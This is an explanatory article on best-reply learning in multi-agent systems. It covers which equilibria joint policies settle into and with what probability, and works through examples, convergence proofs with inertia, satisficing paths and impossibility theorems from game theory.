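# Best-reply learning in multi-agent systems: where joint policies settle, and with what probability

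## What is best-reply updating, and what are the joint policies it moves between?

In best-reply updating, several decision makers share an environment, and each one occasionally switches to the behavior that would serve it best if the others did not change theirs. Economists have used this process since the nineteenth century to model competing firms. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error alongside other learners, use it to design algorithms and predict their outcomes. No one plans or negotiates the outcome, and the process may settle on one of several outcomes or never settle.

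Suppose two delivery robots keep meeting head-on in a narrow corridor, and each has a rule, either keep left or keep right. They pass if their rules match; otherwise they block each other and lose time. LR means that the first robot keeps left and the second keeps right, and LL, RL and RR are defined the same way. LL and RR are stable, because neither robot gains by changing its rule alone. They are also conventions, which *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) defines as patterns of behaviour that are "customary, expected and self-enforcing", with rules of the road as one example.

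If the robots start at LR and only the first revises its rule, the pair moves to RR. If only the second revises, the pair moves to LL. If both revise at once, each adopts the rule the other has just dropped, and they move to RL, where they are still blocked. The same starting point can therefore lead to either convention, and the robots may switch between LR and RL for a while first. The questions are then which outcomes are possible and how probable each one is.

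### Where the idea comes from

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), Cournot imagined two owners of identical springs who sell water in the same market. The owners take turns choosing the quantity that earns them the most given what the other is selling, in what Cournot called "a series of reactions, constantly declining in amplitude". Suppose the price is 1 minus the total quantity sold, and the water costs nothing to produce. The best reply to a rival who sells q is then (1 − q)/2. If one owner starts by selling nothing, the successive replies are 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, with each reply halving the remaining distance to 1/3.

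At that resting point each owner earns 1/9, but each would have earned 1/8 if both had held their sales at 1/4. A resting point of best-reply updating therefore need not be good for the group. Cournot noticed the more profitable arrangement too, and remarked that only "a formal engagement" could keep the owners at it, since each gains for a while by departing from it.

The economist H. Peyton Young contributed most to the version for finite lists of choices. In his 1993 paper *The Evolution of Conventions*, players reply optimally to incomplete records of past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, one convention typically prevails almost all of the time. His 2004 book *Strategic Learning and Its Limits* treats a simpler process, in which players reply only to current behaviour and sometimes keep their current choice even when they could do better. *Decentralized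 Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) extends that process to environments whose state changes as the agents act.

### The game and its policies

The standard model of such an environment is the stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Its finite form has these ingredients:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to N;
- a finite set of states, one of which holds at each step;
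- for each agent, a finite set of actions;
- for each agent, a cost that depends on the current state and on everybody's actions;
- for each agent, a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which sets how much later costs count;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and everybody's actions.

At every step, all agents see the state and act at the same time. Each agent then incurs a cost, and the system moves to a random next state. Each agent aims to minimise the expected value of c₀ + βc₁ + β²c₂ + …, where cₜ is its cost at step t. Many authors maximise rewards instead, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

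A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each state. Unless the text says otherwise, the policies here are deterministic and depend only on the current state, though agents could use more complicated rules that involve chance or memory of past events. A joint policy is a list with one policy for each agent. Updating changes the joint policy, which is easy to confuse with the state of the environment. The state changes far more often, and a robot may pass through thousands of states while the joint policy stays the same.

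*Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (Altabaa, Yongacoglu and Yüksel, 2023) simulates a small game in which two agents share a position on a line from 0 to 1, and both do better the higher it is. Each agent has two actions, + and −. The position rises by 0.1 when their actions match and falls by 0.1 when they differ, with occasional small noise. Each agent sees the position only to the nearest of five levels, so its policy is a list of five actions, one for each level, such as (+, +, −, +, −).

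### Best replies and equilibria

When all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the others' actions in each state are known and can be substituted into the costs and the transition probabilities. The remaining agent then faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting in a changing environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states this as an exact result, which also holds when the other agents randomise, provided one averages over their actions.

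The single-agent problem has a well-understood solution. For each state x and action u, let Q(x, u) be the expected discounted cost of taking u now and acting optimally afterwards. These numbers satisfy

Q(x, u) = c(x, u) + β × (the expected value of the smallest Q in the next state).

Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for Q multiplies the error by at most β each time, so exactly one solution exists. In each state, the agent then picks an action with the smallest Q. It does not need to randomise, because an average of several numbers is never below the smallest of them. The resulting policy is optimal from every starting state.

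A best reply is a policy that is optimal for an agent while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Many authors call it a "best response". At least one deterministic best reply always exists, and there may be several because actions can tie in some states. Their number is the product, over states, of the number of optimal actions in each state.

A strict best reply is a best reply that does better than the agent's current policy from at least one state. An agent whose policy is already optimal therefore has no strict best reply, even if other policies are equally good. A policy that improves on the current one does not count if it is not optimal. Some papers also study a looser rule that allows any improvement. In the version in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024), a dissatisfied agent chooses at random among its current action and every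 action that improves on it.

An agent faces a single-agent problem only while the other agents keep their policies fixed. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the reduction fails when everyone is learning at once, because the problem then changes while the agent is solving it. The algorithm of Altabaa and colleagues avoids this difficulty by letting agents change policy only at set times shared by all. During the exploration phase between those times, all agents hold their policies fixed and learn from experience. Pure best-reply updating omits this learning and assumes that each agent finds its best replies without error.

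An equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best reply. In the line-walking example, an agent's best reply is to copy the other agent's list, so the equilibria are exactly the joint policies in which the two lists are identical.

Every agent always has a deterministic best reply, yet a game may have no deterministic equilibrium. The usual example is matching pennies, in which two agents each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. From heads–heads, the second agent gains by switching to tails. The first then gains by switching to tails, the second by switching back to heads, and the first by switching back to heads, which returns them to the start. If each agent tosses a fair coin instead, neither can improve by changing policy, so this is an equilibrium in randomised policies. Fink and Takahashi, working separately, proved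 in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium if agents may randomise state by state, as Garrido-Merchán recounts. Agents who move only among deterministic policies cannot reach an equilibrium that requires randomising.

Two families of games avoid the problem. In a team game, all agents have the same cost or reward. In a potential game, agents' costs or rewards may differ, but one function of the joint policy rises whenever an agent gains by changing its own policy alone. (Papers that use costs usually define the function to fall instead.) A team's best joint policy is an equilibrium, because an agent that gained by changing its own policy would make the whole team better off, which is impossible. The same argument applies to a joint policy that maximizes the potential function. Arslan and Yüksel point out that a team game may also have worse equilibria.

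### How many joint policies there are

An agent with a actions in each of s states has a multiplied by itself s times, or a^s, policies. The number of joint policies is the product over agents:

number of joint policies = (actions of agent 1)^s × (actions of agent 2)^s × … × (actions of agent N)^s.

The corridor robots have one state and two actions each, so they have 2 × 2 = 4 joint policies. The line-walkers, with two actions and five levels, have 32 policies each and 1,024 joint policies, of which 32 are equilibria. Three agents with four actions each and ten states have 4³⁰ joint policies, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. That last system would be tiny by engineering standards, but a computer that tested a billion joint policies a second would need over 36 years to get through them all.

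The number of states affects the count most, because it is in the exponent. Adding an eleventh state to the last example multiplies the count by 64.

### The best-reply graph

The best-reply graph has a point for each joint policy and an arrow from one point to another wherever a single agent can make that move by switching to a strict best reply. In the corridor game, LR and RL each have one arrow to LL and one to RR, and no arrow leaves LL or RR. A joint policy is an equilibrium exactly when no arrow leaves it.

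Arslan and Yüksel draw the graph of a game with two equilibria and a loop of four joint policies that agents could in principle go around forever. At least one arrow leads out of the loop, and from every joint policy in the graph at least one path of arrows ends at an equilibrium, which makes the game weakly acyclic. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic, because no arrow leads out of its loop.

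The best-reply graph doesn't show how much an agent gains by switching or how good an equilibrium is for anyone. Two games with quite different costs can therefore have the same graph. If the agents in both games follow the same updating rule and choose based only on their sets of best replies, the two joint policies will move in the same way.

### From arrows to probabilities

Turning the map into a process requires a rule for who moves and when. In one-at-a-time updating, a single agent revises its policy at each update, for example in a fixed rotation or by random selection. The joint policy then moves along the arrows. Arslan and Yüksel object that this requires prior agreement about whose turn it is, which is awkward for agents that may not know the others exist.

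In simultaneous updating all agents may change policy at the same update. Each replies to what the others were doing before the update, and the joint policy can jump to points that no single arrow reaches, as with the robots' move from LR to RL. Inertia tempers this. It is the probability that an agent keeps its policy at an update although it has a better one. In the process that Arslan and Yüksel adopt from Young, each agent does the following at every update:

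1. If its policy is a best reply to the others' present policies, it keeps the policy.
2. Otherwise it keeps the policy anyway with a probability equal to its inertia.
3. If it does move, it picks one of its best replies, all with equal chance.

For example, if inertia is one half and a dissatisfied agent has four tied best replies, it moves to each of the four with probability 1/8. The agents randomize independently, so sometimes only one of them moves, even without coordination. Altabaa and colleagues analyse a wider class of rules, in which a dissatisfied agent may draw its next policy from any fixed probability distribution that depends on its set of best replies.

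Under any of these rules with a fixed lottery, the chances for the next joint policy depend only on the present one. How the agents got there makes no difference. A process with that property is a Markov chain, and one can picture it as a token that hops between points with a fixed probability for each hop. (A fixed rotation fits the same description if one also notes whose turn is next.) For the corridor robots, with simultaneous updating and inertia of one half for both, the picture is this:

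```
               LR   (stays: 1/4)
             / ^| \
        1/4 /  ||  \ 1/4
           v   ||   v
         LL    ||    RR
           ^   ||   ^
        1/4 \  ||  / 1/4
             \ |v /
               RL   (stays: 1/4)
```

The two vertical arrows also have probability 1/4 each. At LR, each robot moves with probability 1/2, so four outcomes are equally likely: neither robot moves, only the first moves (to RR), only the second moves (to LL), or both move (to RL).

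LL and RR are absorbing, meaning that the token never leaves once it reaches either. LR and RL are transient, meaning that the token may come back to them for a time but eventually leaves them for good. In general, every equilibrium is absorbing under these rules, and the other joint policies are all transient if the updating rule offers some route, however improbable, from each of them to an equilibrium. Where no such route exists, the token can end up moving forever among the members of a sink set. A sink set is a smallest set of joint policies that updating cannot leave, so an equilibrium is a sink set with one member. The four joint policies of matching pennies also form a sink set.

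### Two meanings of "probability of convergence"

Researchers use this phrase for two different quantities, and the numbers are not comparable.

In the first meaning, the game's costs and transitions are fixed, and chance determines who moves, which of several best replies an agent picks, and perhaps where the process starts. Altabaa and colleagues use the phrase this way when they derive the probability of ending at each equilibrium. By symmetry, the robots at LR reach each convention with probability one half, and they reach one or the other with probability 1.

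In the second meaning, the game itself is random. In *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022) draw every payoff independently at random, run the process on the resulting game, and ask how often it reaches an equilibrium. Their games have a single state, so a policy is just an action.

A game with two agents and two actions each shows how much the meanings differ. With random payoffs, each agent's better action against each of the other's two actions is a coin toss, so four tosses give 16 equally likely best-reply graphs. Two of these are matching-pennies loops, one for each direction of travel. The other 14 have no loop, so agents who take turns must reach an equilibrium from any start. The probability of convergence in the second meaning is therefore 14/16, or 7/8. Within any single game, however, the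 probability is either 1, if the graph has no loop, or 0, if it does.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) uses both meanings of probability in one result. It shows that updating with inertia converges "almost surely" in at least a proportion 1 − e^(−cn) of single-state games that have a deterministic equilibrium, where n is the number of agents, c is a positive constant, and n is large enough relative to the number of actions. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random updates in one game, while the proportion is taken over games. An engineer with a particular system and known costs needs the first kind of probability, which can't be inferred from the proportion of games, however close to 1 it is.

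## When is best-reply updating certain to reach an equilibrium?

With inertia, the corridor robots settle with probability 1 because their game is weakly acyclic. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic, and its players never settle.

### Weakly acyclic games

Arslan and Yüksel call a path of arrows in the best-reply graph a strict best reply path. A game is weakly acyclic if every joint policy has at least one such path to an equilibrium.

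Best-reply updating is certain to reach an equilibrium in every team game. A strict best reply lowers the agent's expected cost from at least one starting state and raises it from none. All agents in a team have the same cost, so the sum of this cost over all starting states falls along every arrow in the graph. The path therefore never returns to a joint policy it has left. There are finitely many joint policies, so the path must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium, where no agent has a strict best reply. The same argument works for potential games, with the potential function in place of the team's total cost.

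The graphs of team games and potential games contain no loops, so agents who take turns must reach an equilibrium in any order, provided no agent waits forever for its turn. Other weakly acyclic games contain loops. For example, two agents might play matching pennies while a third controls a switch. The usual rules apply when the switch is off, but both players win if their coins match when it is on. The third agent always earns more with the switch on. While it is off, the first two agents can cycle through the usual loop, but an arrow leads out of the loop at every point because the third agent can turn the switch on. The first two would cycle forever if they took all the turns, but if the agents draw lots for each turn, the third agent eventually gets one and the group then settles.

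A game can have an equilibrium without being weakly acyclic. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* gives the following example, in which the first agent picks the row, the second picks the column, and each cell lists their rewards in that order.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| **M** | 0 each | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
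| **B** | 0 each | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |

The only deterministic equilibrium is (T, L), which is far better for both agents than any other cell. But the four cells at the lower right form a matching-pennies loop. Neither agent's best reply leads out of the loop, so agents who start there never reach (T, L), where each would get 9.

### Why inertia guarantees convergence

In a weakly acyclic game, agents don't need to take turns to reach an equilibrium if they update simultaneously with inertia λ. As before, a satisfied agent (one whose policy is already a best reply) keeps its policy. A dissatisfied agent switches to a random best reply with probability 1 − λ and otherwise keeps its policy.

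If λ lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every agent, this process reaches an equilibrium with probability 1. The proof, which Arslan and Yüksel take from Young, has four steps:

1. For every joint policy, take a shortest strict best reply path to an equilibrium. Let L be the length of the longest of these paths.
2. The process follows the next arrow on a path if one particular agent switches to one particular best reply while all other dissatisfied agents keep their policies. Inertia gives this combination a positive probability.
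3. The process therefore follows the whole path with positive probability. If the path has fewer than L steps, the process simply waits at the equilibrium for the remaining updates. Let p_min be the probability of being at an equilibrium after L updates, from the start where that probability is smallest. Then p_min is positive.
4. If the process has not settled after L updates, it is at some other joint policy, and from there it again has at least a p_min chance of settling within L updates. After n such rounds,

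probability of not having settled after nL updates ≤ (1 − p_min)^n.

The right-hand side goes to zero as n grows, so the probability that updating never settles is zero. Such a run is still possible, just as a fair coin could land tails forever.

The guarantee is only that joint policies reach some equilibrium, which may be a poor one. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019) point out in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* that some of a team's equilibria can be arbitrarily worse than its best.

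Without inertia the second step of the proof fails. If both corridor robots always switch when dissatisfied, they alternate between LR and RL forever, even though they form a team. For such cases one can look for conditions on the sequence of best replies itself. Manatphaiboon, Monden and Yücel (2026), in *Toward Convergence in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for multi-agent policy iteration, in which agents repeatedly evaluate the current joint policy and then improve their own parts of it. They identify two sufficient conditions:

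- each agent's set of best replies becomes stable, as a result of values that never get worse from one iteration to the next;
- each agent's set of best replies only ever shrinks, until it reaches a set that no longer changes.

The shrinking condition does not require the agents' values to improve at every iteration. The alternating robots violate both conditions, since the first robot's only best reply is "right" at one update and "left" at the next. The proofs cover pure coordination games, in which the agents' interests do not conflict. The extension to other games is a conjecture. These conditions are harder to use than weak acyclicity because they depend on how a run unfolds as well as on the game.

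### How weak the bound is

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, derive an explicit lower bound on p_min. Suppose that N agents all have inertia λ and that none has more than M policies. The agent that should move does so with probability 1 − λ, and it picks the right best reply with probability at least 1/M. The other N − 1 agents all stay put with probability at least λ^(N−1). The path has at most L steps, so

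p_min ≥ ((1 − λ) × λ^(N−1) / M)^L.

The bound is largest when the inertia λ is 1 − 1/N. At that value, an average of one agent moves per update if every agent is dissatisfied. With ten agents, (1 − λ) × λ^(N−1) is about 0.039 when λ = 0.9 but about 0.001 when λ = 0.5.

The number of updates that guarantees at least a 99% chance of having settled is L times the smallest n for which (1 − p_min)^n is at most 0.01. The table gives this number with the lower bound in place of p_min. The first two rows are the corridor robots and the line-walkers, whose only best reply is to copy each other's list. The third row is the system of three agents with four actions and ten states, with L assumed to be 3.

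| System | Policies per agent | L | Inertia | Lower bound on p_min | Updates for 99%, from the bound | Updates for 99%, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor robots | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 35 | 7 |
| Line-walkers | 32 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/128 | 588 | 7 |
| Three agents, ten states | 1,048,576 | 3 | 2/3 | 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 4.9 × 10²¹ | depends on the costs |

In the first two systems, the pair settles whenever exactly one of the two agents moves. This has probability one half at each update, so seven updates are enough for a 99% chance of settling. In the third, the bound guarantees a 99% chance only after more than 4,000 times as many updates as it would take to try every joint policy once.

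The bound is loose mainly because it divides by M. A dissatisfied agent chooses only among its best replies, rather than among all its policies, and it often has just one. If every agent in the third system always had a single best reply, M could be dropped from the formula, the lower bound would be (4/27)³, or about 0.003, and about 4,200 updates would be enough. The bound also counts only one path from each start, although many may lead to an equilibrium, and it leaves out every path on which two agents move at once. L is also unknown until someone searches the graph. The formula is useful for proving that convergence happens and that the chance of not having settled falls geometrically, but it gives a poor estimate of how long a particular system will take.

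Gao and colleagues need the bound for agents that estimate their best replies from experience, which adds errors that the calculation above leaves out.

### Letting dissatisfied agents try anything

In the game with the 9s, agents get stuck because they switch only to best replies. Under a looser rule, satisfied agents keep their policies, but dissatisfied agents can switch to any policy, including one that makes them worse off. A sequence of joint policies that obeys this rule is a satisficing path. Every strict best reply path is a satisficing path, but not every satisficing path is a strict best reply path.

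The looser rule lets the agents leave the loop in that game. At (M, C) the first agent is satisfied with its reward of 2, but the second agent is dissatisfied with its reward of 1. If the second agent tries L, both rewards drop to 0. Both agents are then dissatisfied, so both may move, and the pair can go straight to (T, L). If each dissatisfied agent picks among its three actions with equal chance, the pair reaches (T, L) with probability 1, taking an average of 24 updates from any cell in the loop.

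*Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* calls a game generalized weakly acyclic if every start has a satisficing path to an equilibrium through deterministic joint policies. It proves that this equal-chance process converges with probability 1 from every start in exactly these games. Convergence in these games follows from the same p_min argument, with satisficing paths in place of best-reply paths. In any other game, some start has no such path, so the process cannot reach an equilibrium from there.

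Even this much freedom does not help in every game that has a deterministic equilibrium. The same paper gives this counterexample:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 each | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| **M** | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| **B** | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

The only deterministic equilibrium is again (T, L), but ties make it unreachable. When the second agent plays L, the first agent gets 1 from every row, so it is already satisfied and never moves to T. Likewise, when the first agent plays T, the second gets 1 from every column and never moves to L. The agents also cannot both move to the equilibrium at once, because exactly one of them is dissatisfied at every other joint policy.

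With two agents, ties of this kind are the only obstacle. A two-agent game is generalized weakly acyclic if it has an equilibrium in which at least one agent's policy is its only best reply. This condition is not enough with three agents. The paper constructs a three-agent game with a single equilibrium, where every agent receives a payoff of 9 and each agent's policy is its only best reply. No satisficing path reaches that equilibrium from any joint policy at which exactly two agents are satisfied.

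These results also apply to stochastic games if one treats each deterministic policy as a single action. They cover weakly acyclic games and symmetric games with a deterministic equilibrium.

Convergence under the wider guarantee can be very slow. If three dissatisfied agents have 4¹⁰ policies each and each draws one with equal chance, they land on a particular equilibrium in a single round with probability 1 in 4³⁰. Best-reply updating is more restrictive, but it narrows the search by using what each agent knows about its own costs.

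### Paths through randomised policies

Matching pennies has no deterministic equilibrium, so a rule that uses only deterministic policies cannot reach an equilibrium in that game. Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* that if agents may also randomise, every game with a single state and finitely many agents and actions has a satisficing path from every joint policy to an equilibrium. The starting joint policy and the equilibrium may both be randomised, and a dissatisfied agent may switch to any randomised policy along the way.

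The path in their proof begins by making things worse. As long as possible, the dissatisfied agents change their policies so that they all remain dissatisfied and at least one satisfied agent becomes dissatisfied too. This phase can end in two ways:

- Nobody is satisfied any more. Then everyone is free to move, and the group jumps straight to an equilibrium.
- Some agents remain satisfied whatever the others do, as long as the others all stay dissatisfied. The proof then holds the satisfied agents fixed. The others face a smaller game among themselves, which has an equilibrium of its own, and they jump to it. The remaining question is whether this jump upsets the agents that did not move. It does not, because joint policies at which they are satisfied come arbitrarily close to the target, and the amount an agent could gain by switching varies continuously with the joint policy. If that amount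 is zero all the way to the target, it is zero at the target.

In matching pennies, the path to equilibrium takes two updates. When both agents show heads, the first wins and the second loses. Suppose the second agent switches to showing tails with probability 0.6. It would do better to show tails always, so it remains dissatisfied. The first agent now wins less than half the time with heads, so it becomes dissatisfied too. Both can then switch to tossing fair coins. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that, in general, the path never needs more updates than there are agents.

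This theorem shows that a path to equilibrium exists, but it gives no convergence rate or probability. The p_min argument requires only that a dissatisfied agent drawing at random has a positive chance of picking the right policy. That holds for finitely many deterministic policies but fails for randomised ones, because an agent drawing from a continuous range picks exactly one half with probability zero. Yongacoglu and colleagues warn against reading the proof as a learning algorithm, since an outside analyst chooses every step and must know an equilibrium in advance to make the final jump.

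A practical version would have to accept policies that are nearly best replies. In regret testing, an algorithm that Foster and Young published in 2006, an agent keeps its policy if its reward is within a small margin of the best possible, and otherwise draws a new policy at random. It is unknown whether the path theorem still holds with such a margin. The margin enlarges the set of acceptable end points, but it also lets more agents keep their policies, and the proof depends on agents changing them.

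The theorem also does not cover stochastic games with several states. Earlier work proved that satisficing paths exist for two agents, and for any number of agents in symmetric games. The general case with three or more agents remains open, because the proof relies on a simple relationship between rewards and randomised policies that no longer holds when there are several states.

### Why no smooth rule works in every game

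Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, show that no rule in a large class leads to equilibrium in all games. They consider agents that may randomise and that adjust their policies continuously over time. The process is uncoupled if each agent's adjustment depends on its own rewards and everyone's current policies, but not on the others' rewards. Best-reply updating meets this condition, since an agent can find its best reply without knowing the others' rewards.

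The theorem also assumes that movement is deterministic, depends only on the current joint policy, and varies smoothly with it, and that small deviations near the equilibrium die out at an exponential rate. Under these assumptions, no uncoupled process converges to equilibrium in every game, even among single-equilibrium games that differ only slightly from one particular example. The result holds even if the agents do not play best replies or improve their rewards.

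One of the examples has three agents with two actions each. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose agent 1 picks its first action with probability 0.51 while the others stay at 0.5. Someone can change agent 3's rewards slightly so that this joint policy is the only equilibrium of the altered game.
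2. A process that always converges must stand still at the equilibrium of the altered game, so agent 1 does not move there.
3. Agent 1's own rewards are the same in both games. Since the process is uncoupled, agent 1 does not move at that joint policy in the original game either.
4. The same holds for the other agents, so no agent corrects its own small deviation from the fair coin.

The matrix that describes movement near the equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so they add up to zero. The real parts of the eigenvalues are the growth rates of small deviations, and these also add up to zero. The growth rates therefore can't all be negative, which they would have to be for all deviations to die out.

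The convergence result for best replies with inertia covers only weakly acyclic games, so it does not contradict this theorem. The example above is not weakly acyclic because it has no deterministic equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled process does converge in certain families of games, including two-agent zero-sum games, two-agent potential games and dominance-solvable games, which agents can solve by repeatedly discarding inferior actions. They add that an agent who knows the family can sometimes infer something about the others' rewards. In a two-agent zero-sum game, for instance, one agent's rewards determine the other's.

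*Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) also shows that agents that experiment at random and recall the last two periods can reach a deterministic equilibrium with probability 1 in any single-state game that has one. A simple rule illustrates how the second period helps. An agent repeats its action if nobody's action changed between the last two periods and its own was a best reply; otherwise it draws an action at random. If the group repeats a joint action that is not an equilibrium, some agent is not playing a best reply, so it draws at random and may change its action. After that change, all the agents draw at random, including those that were playing best replies, and they may then play an equilibrium twice in a row, after which nobody changes action. This rule would reach an equilibrium even in the game with ties, where satisficing paths fail.

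### Obstacles that remain when agents know everything

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem leaves open whether agents fail to converge only because they lack information about each other's rewards. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the uncoupled assumption, so each agent's movement may depend on everybody's rewards. It still requires the process to be deterministic, to vary continuously with the joint policy, and to stand still at every equilibrium. Convergence here means that some continuous function of the joint policy falls whenever the group is not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

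In one game with two agents and three actions each, no continuous learning process converges to the set of equilibria from every starting point. The equilibria form a closed ring in the four-dimensional space of randomised joint policies. A process that converged to the ring from everywhere would continuously squeeze the whole space into a thin band around it. A standard result in topology rules this out because the band has a hole and the space does not.

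This result depends on how convergence is defined. Milionis and colleagues discuss a process on a disc in which every interior point drifts upwards until it reaches the rim, and only points on the rim stand still. Even so, the process does not count as convergent. A path can start very near the bottom of the rim and end at the top, so no continuous function can decrease along the path and still have the same value all round the rim. In practice, tiny disturbances at the top could carry the process around the rim to the bottom, from where it would cross the disc again.

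A ring of equilibria is unusual, since slight random changes to the rewards almost always break it up into isolated points. For games without such degeneracies, Milionis and colleagues construct a process that converges. It heads straight for an equilibrium chosen in advance, slowing down as the agents' potential gains from switching shrink. Someone must compute that equilibrium first, and no efficient method for doing so is known. An earlier version of the work, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), extends the impossibility result to approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the result holds for amounts up to about 0.09, and it still holds after small changes to the rewards. But it requires the process's resting places to be exactly the approximate equilibria, which is a stronger demand.

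Giving agents memory may not be enough to avoid this theorem. Milionis and colleagues report that, under further assumptions, the impossibility returns when what the agents remember is counted as part of the current position. Random processes do avoid it. Even repeatedly jumping to a uniformly random joint policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though the time needed grows exponentially.

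Even outside the degenerate games, a deterministic process may not be able to work efficiently. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that P would equal PPAD if every game had a convergent process that was "locally tractable", which roughly means that its next movement is easy to compute. P is the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently, and PPAD is a class of search problems that includes finding an equilibrium. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, so a proof of the conjecture would be strong evidence that some games have no such process.

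## Why do the starting point and the order of updates change the outcome?

When a game has several equilibria, knowing that the agents will settle does not tell anyone where. Take a team of two agents in which the first picks the row, the second picks the column, and both receive the reward in the cell:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| **M** | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| **B** | 1 | 8 | 7 |

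The equilibria are (T, L), worth 9, and (B, C), worth 8. Suppose the agents start at (T, C) and take turns. If the first agent begins, it switches to B, the best row in column C, and the pair reaches (B, C). If the second agent begins, it switches to L, and the pair reaches (T, L).

### Basins

The basin of an equilibrium is the set of starting joint policies that lead to it. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024), in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, study basins for two agents who alternate in a fixed order and never face ties. Every start then belongs to exactly one basin. They point out that the opening agent's own starting choice has no effect, because its first move is a reply to the other agent's choice. If the first agent opens, the basins are therefore whole columns: L leads to (T, L), while C and R lead to (B, C). If the second agent opens,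 they are whole rows: T leads to (T, L), while M and B lead to (B, C). Putting the two cases together gives the outcome from each start:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | (T, L) | depends on who opens | depends on who opens |
| **M** | depends on who opens | (B, C) | (B, C) |
| **B** | depends on who opens | (B, C) | (B, C) |

Suppose a fair coin picks which agent updates at each step. One start always leads to (T, L), and the four starts whose outcome depends on which agent updates first lead to each equilibrium with probability 1/2. If all nine starts are equally likely, the pair ends at (T, L) with probability (1 + 4 × 1/2)/9 = 1/3, even though (T, L) is the better equilibrium.

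Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, call a start committed if it leads to the same equilibrium under every order of updates in which all agents keep getting turns. Several agents may update at once in these orders. Five of the nine starts above are committed.

### Two agents and two conventions

The corridor game is small enough to work out in full. Its two conventions are A and B, and AB means that agent 1 follows A and agent 2 follows B. The calculation assumes only that each agent's single best reply is to match the other, so the probabilities would be the same even if AA were worth far more than BB.

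As with the corridor robots, an agent that moves alone from AB adopts the other's convention, while two agents that always move swap forever. With inertias λ₁ and λ₂, each update has four possible results:

| Who moves | Probability | From AB to | From BA to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | λ₁λ₂ | AB | BA |
| Only agent 1 | (1 − λ₁)λ₂ | BB | AA |
| Only agent 2 | λ₁(1 − λ₂) | AA | BB |
| Both | (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) | BA | AB |

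Let x be the probability of ending at AA from AB. Exchanging the names of the conventions turns AB into BA, so the probability of ending at AA from BA equals the probability of ending at BB from AB. That is 1 − x, because the pair settles with probability 1. Adding up the four cases from AB gives

x = λ₁(1 − λ₂) + λ₁λ₂x + (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)(1 − x).

Collecting the terms in x gives x(2 − λ₁ − λ₂) = 1 − λ₂, and so

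**probability of ending on A = (1 − λ₂)/(2 − λ₁ − λ₂).**

The numerator is agent 2's chance of moving when dissatisfied, and the denominator is the sum of both agents' chances. Agent 1's convention therefore prevails more often when agent 2 is more likely to move. In general, the convention of the agent less likely to move tends to prevail. The odds are the same as if one agent moved per update, chosen at random in proportion to these chances.

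The pair settles whenever exactly one agent moves. This has the same probability from AB and from BA, so

expected number of updates = 1/(λ₁(1 − λ₂) + (1 − λ₁)λ₂).

With λ₁ = 0.25 and λ₂ = 0.75, a pair that starts at AB ends on A with probability 0.25 and takes 1.6 updates on average. The pair settles on A if agent 2 moves alone, which has probability 0.0625, and on B if agent 1 moves alone, which has probability 0.5625. A pair that settles at the first update therefore settles on A only one time in ten. With probability 0.1875, both agents move and swap actions, which takes the pair to BA. These swaps improve agent 1's chances because the odds are reversed at BA, where the pair settles on A if agent 1 moves alone.

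Altabaa and colleagues use these same inertias when they simulate the line-walkers. The agents start with opposite actions at all five levels. Because they only copy each other, the two starting lists correspond to A and B, and the other 30 lists never occur. If the agents found their best replies without error, they would end with agent 1's list in a quarter of runs. Altabaa and colleagues added inertia for the simulation. Their main algorithm has none, and with exact replies the agents would exchange lists forever from this start.

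In larger games the same bookkeeping needs one equation for each transient joint policy, which a single matrix formula can solve together.

### Very low inertia and no inertia

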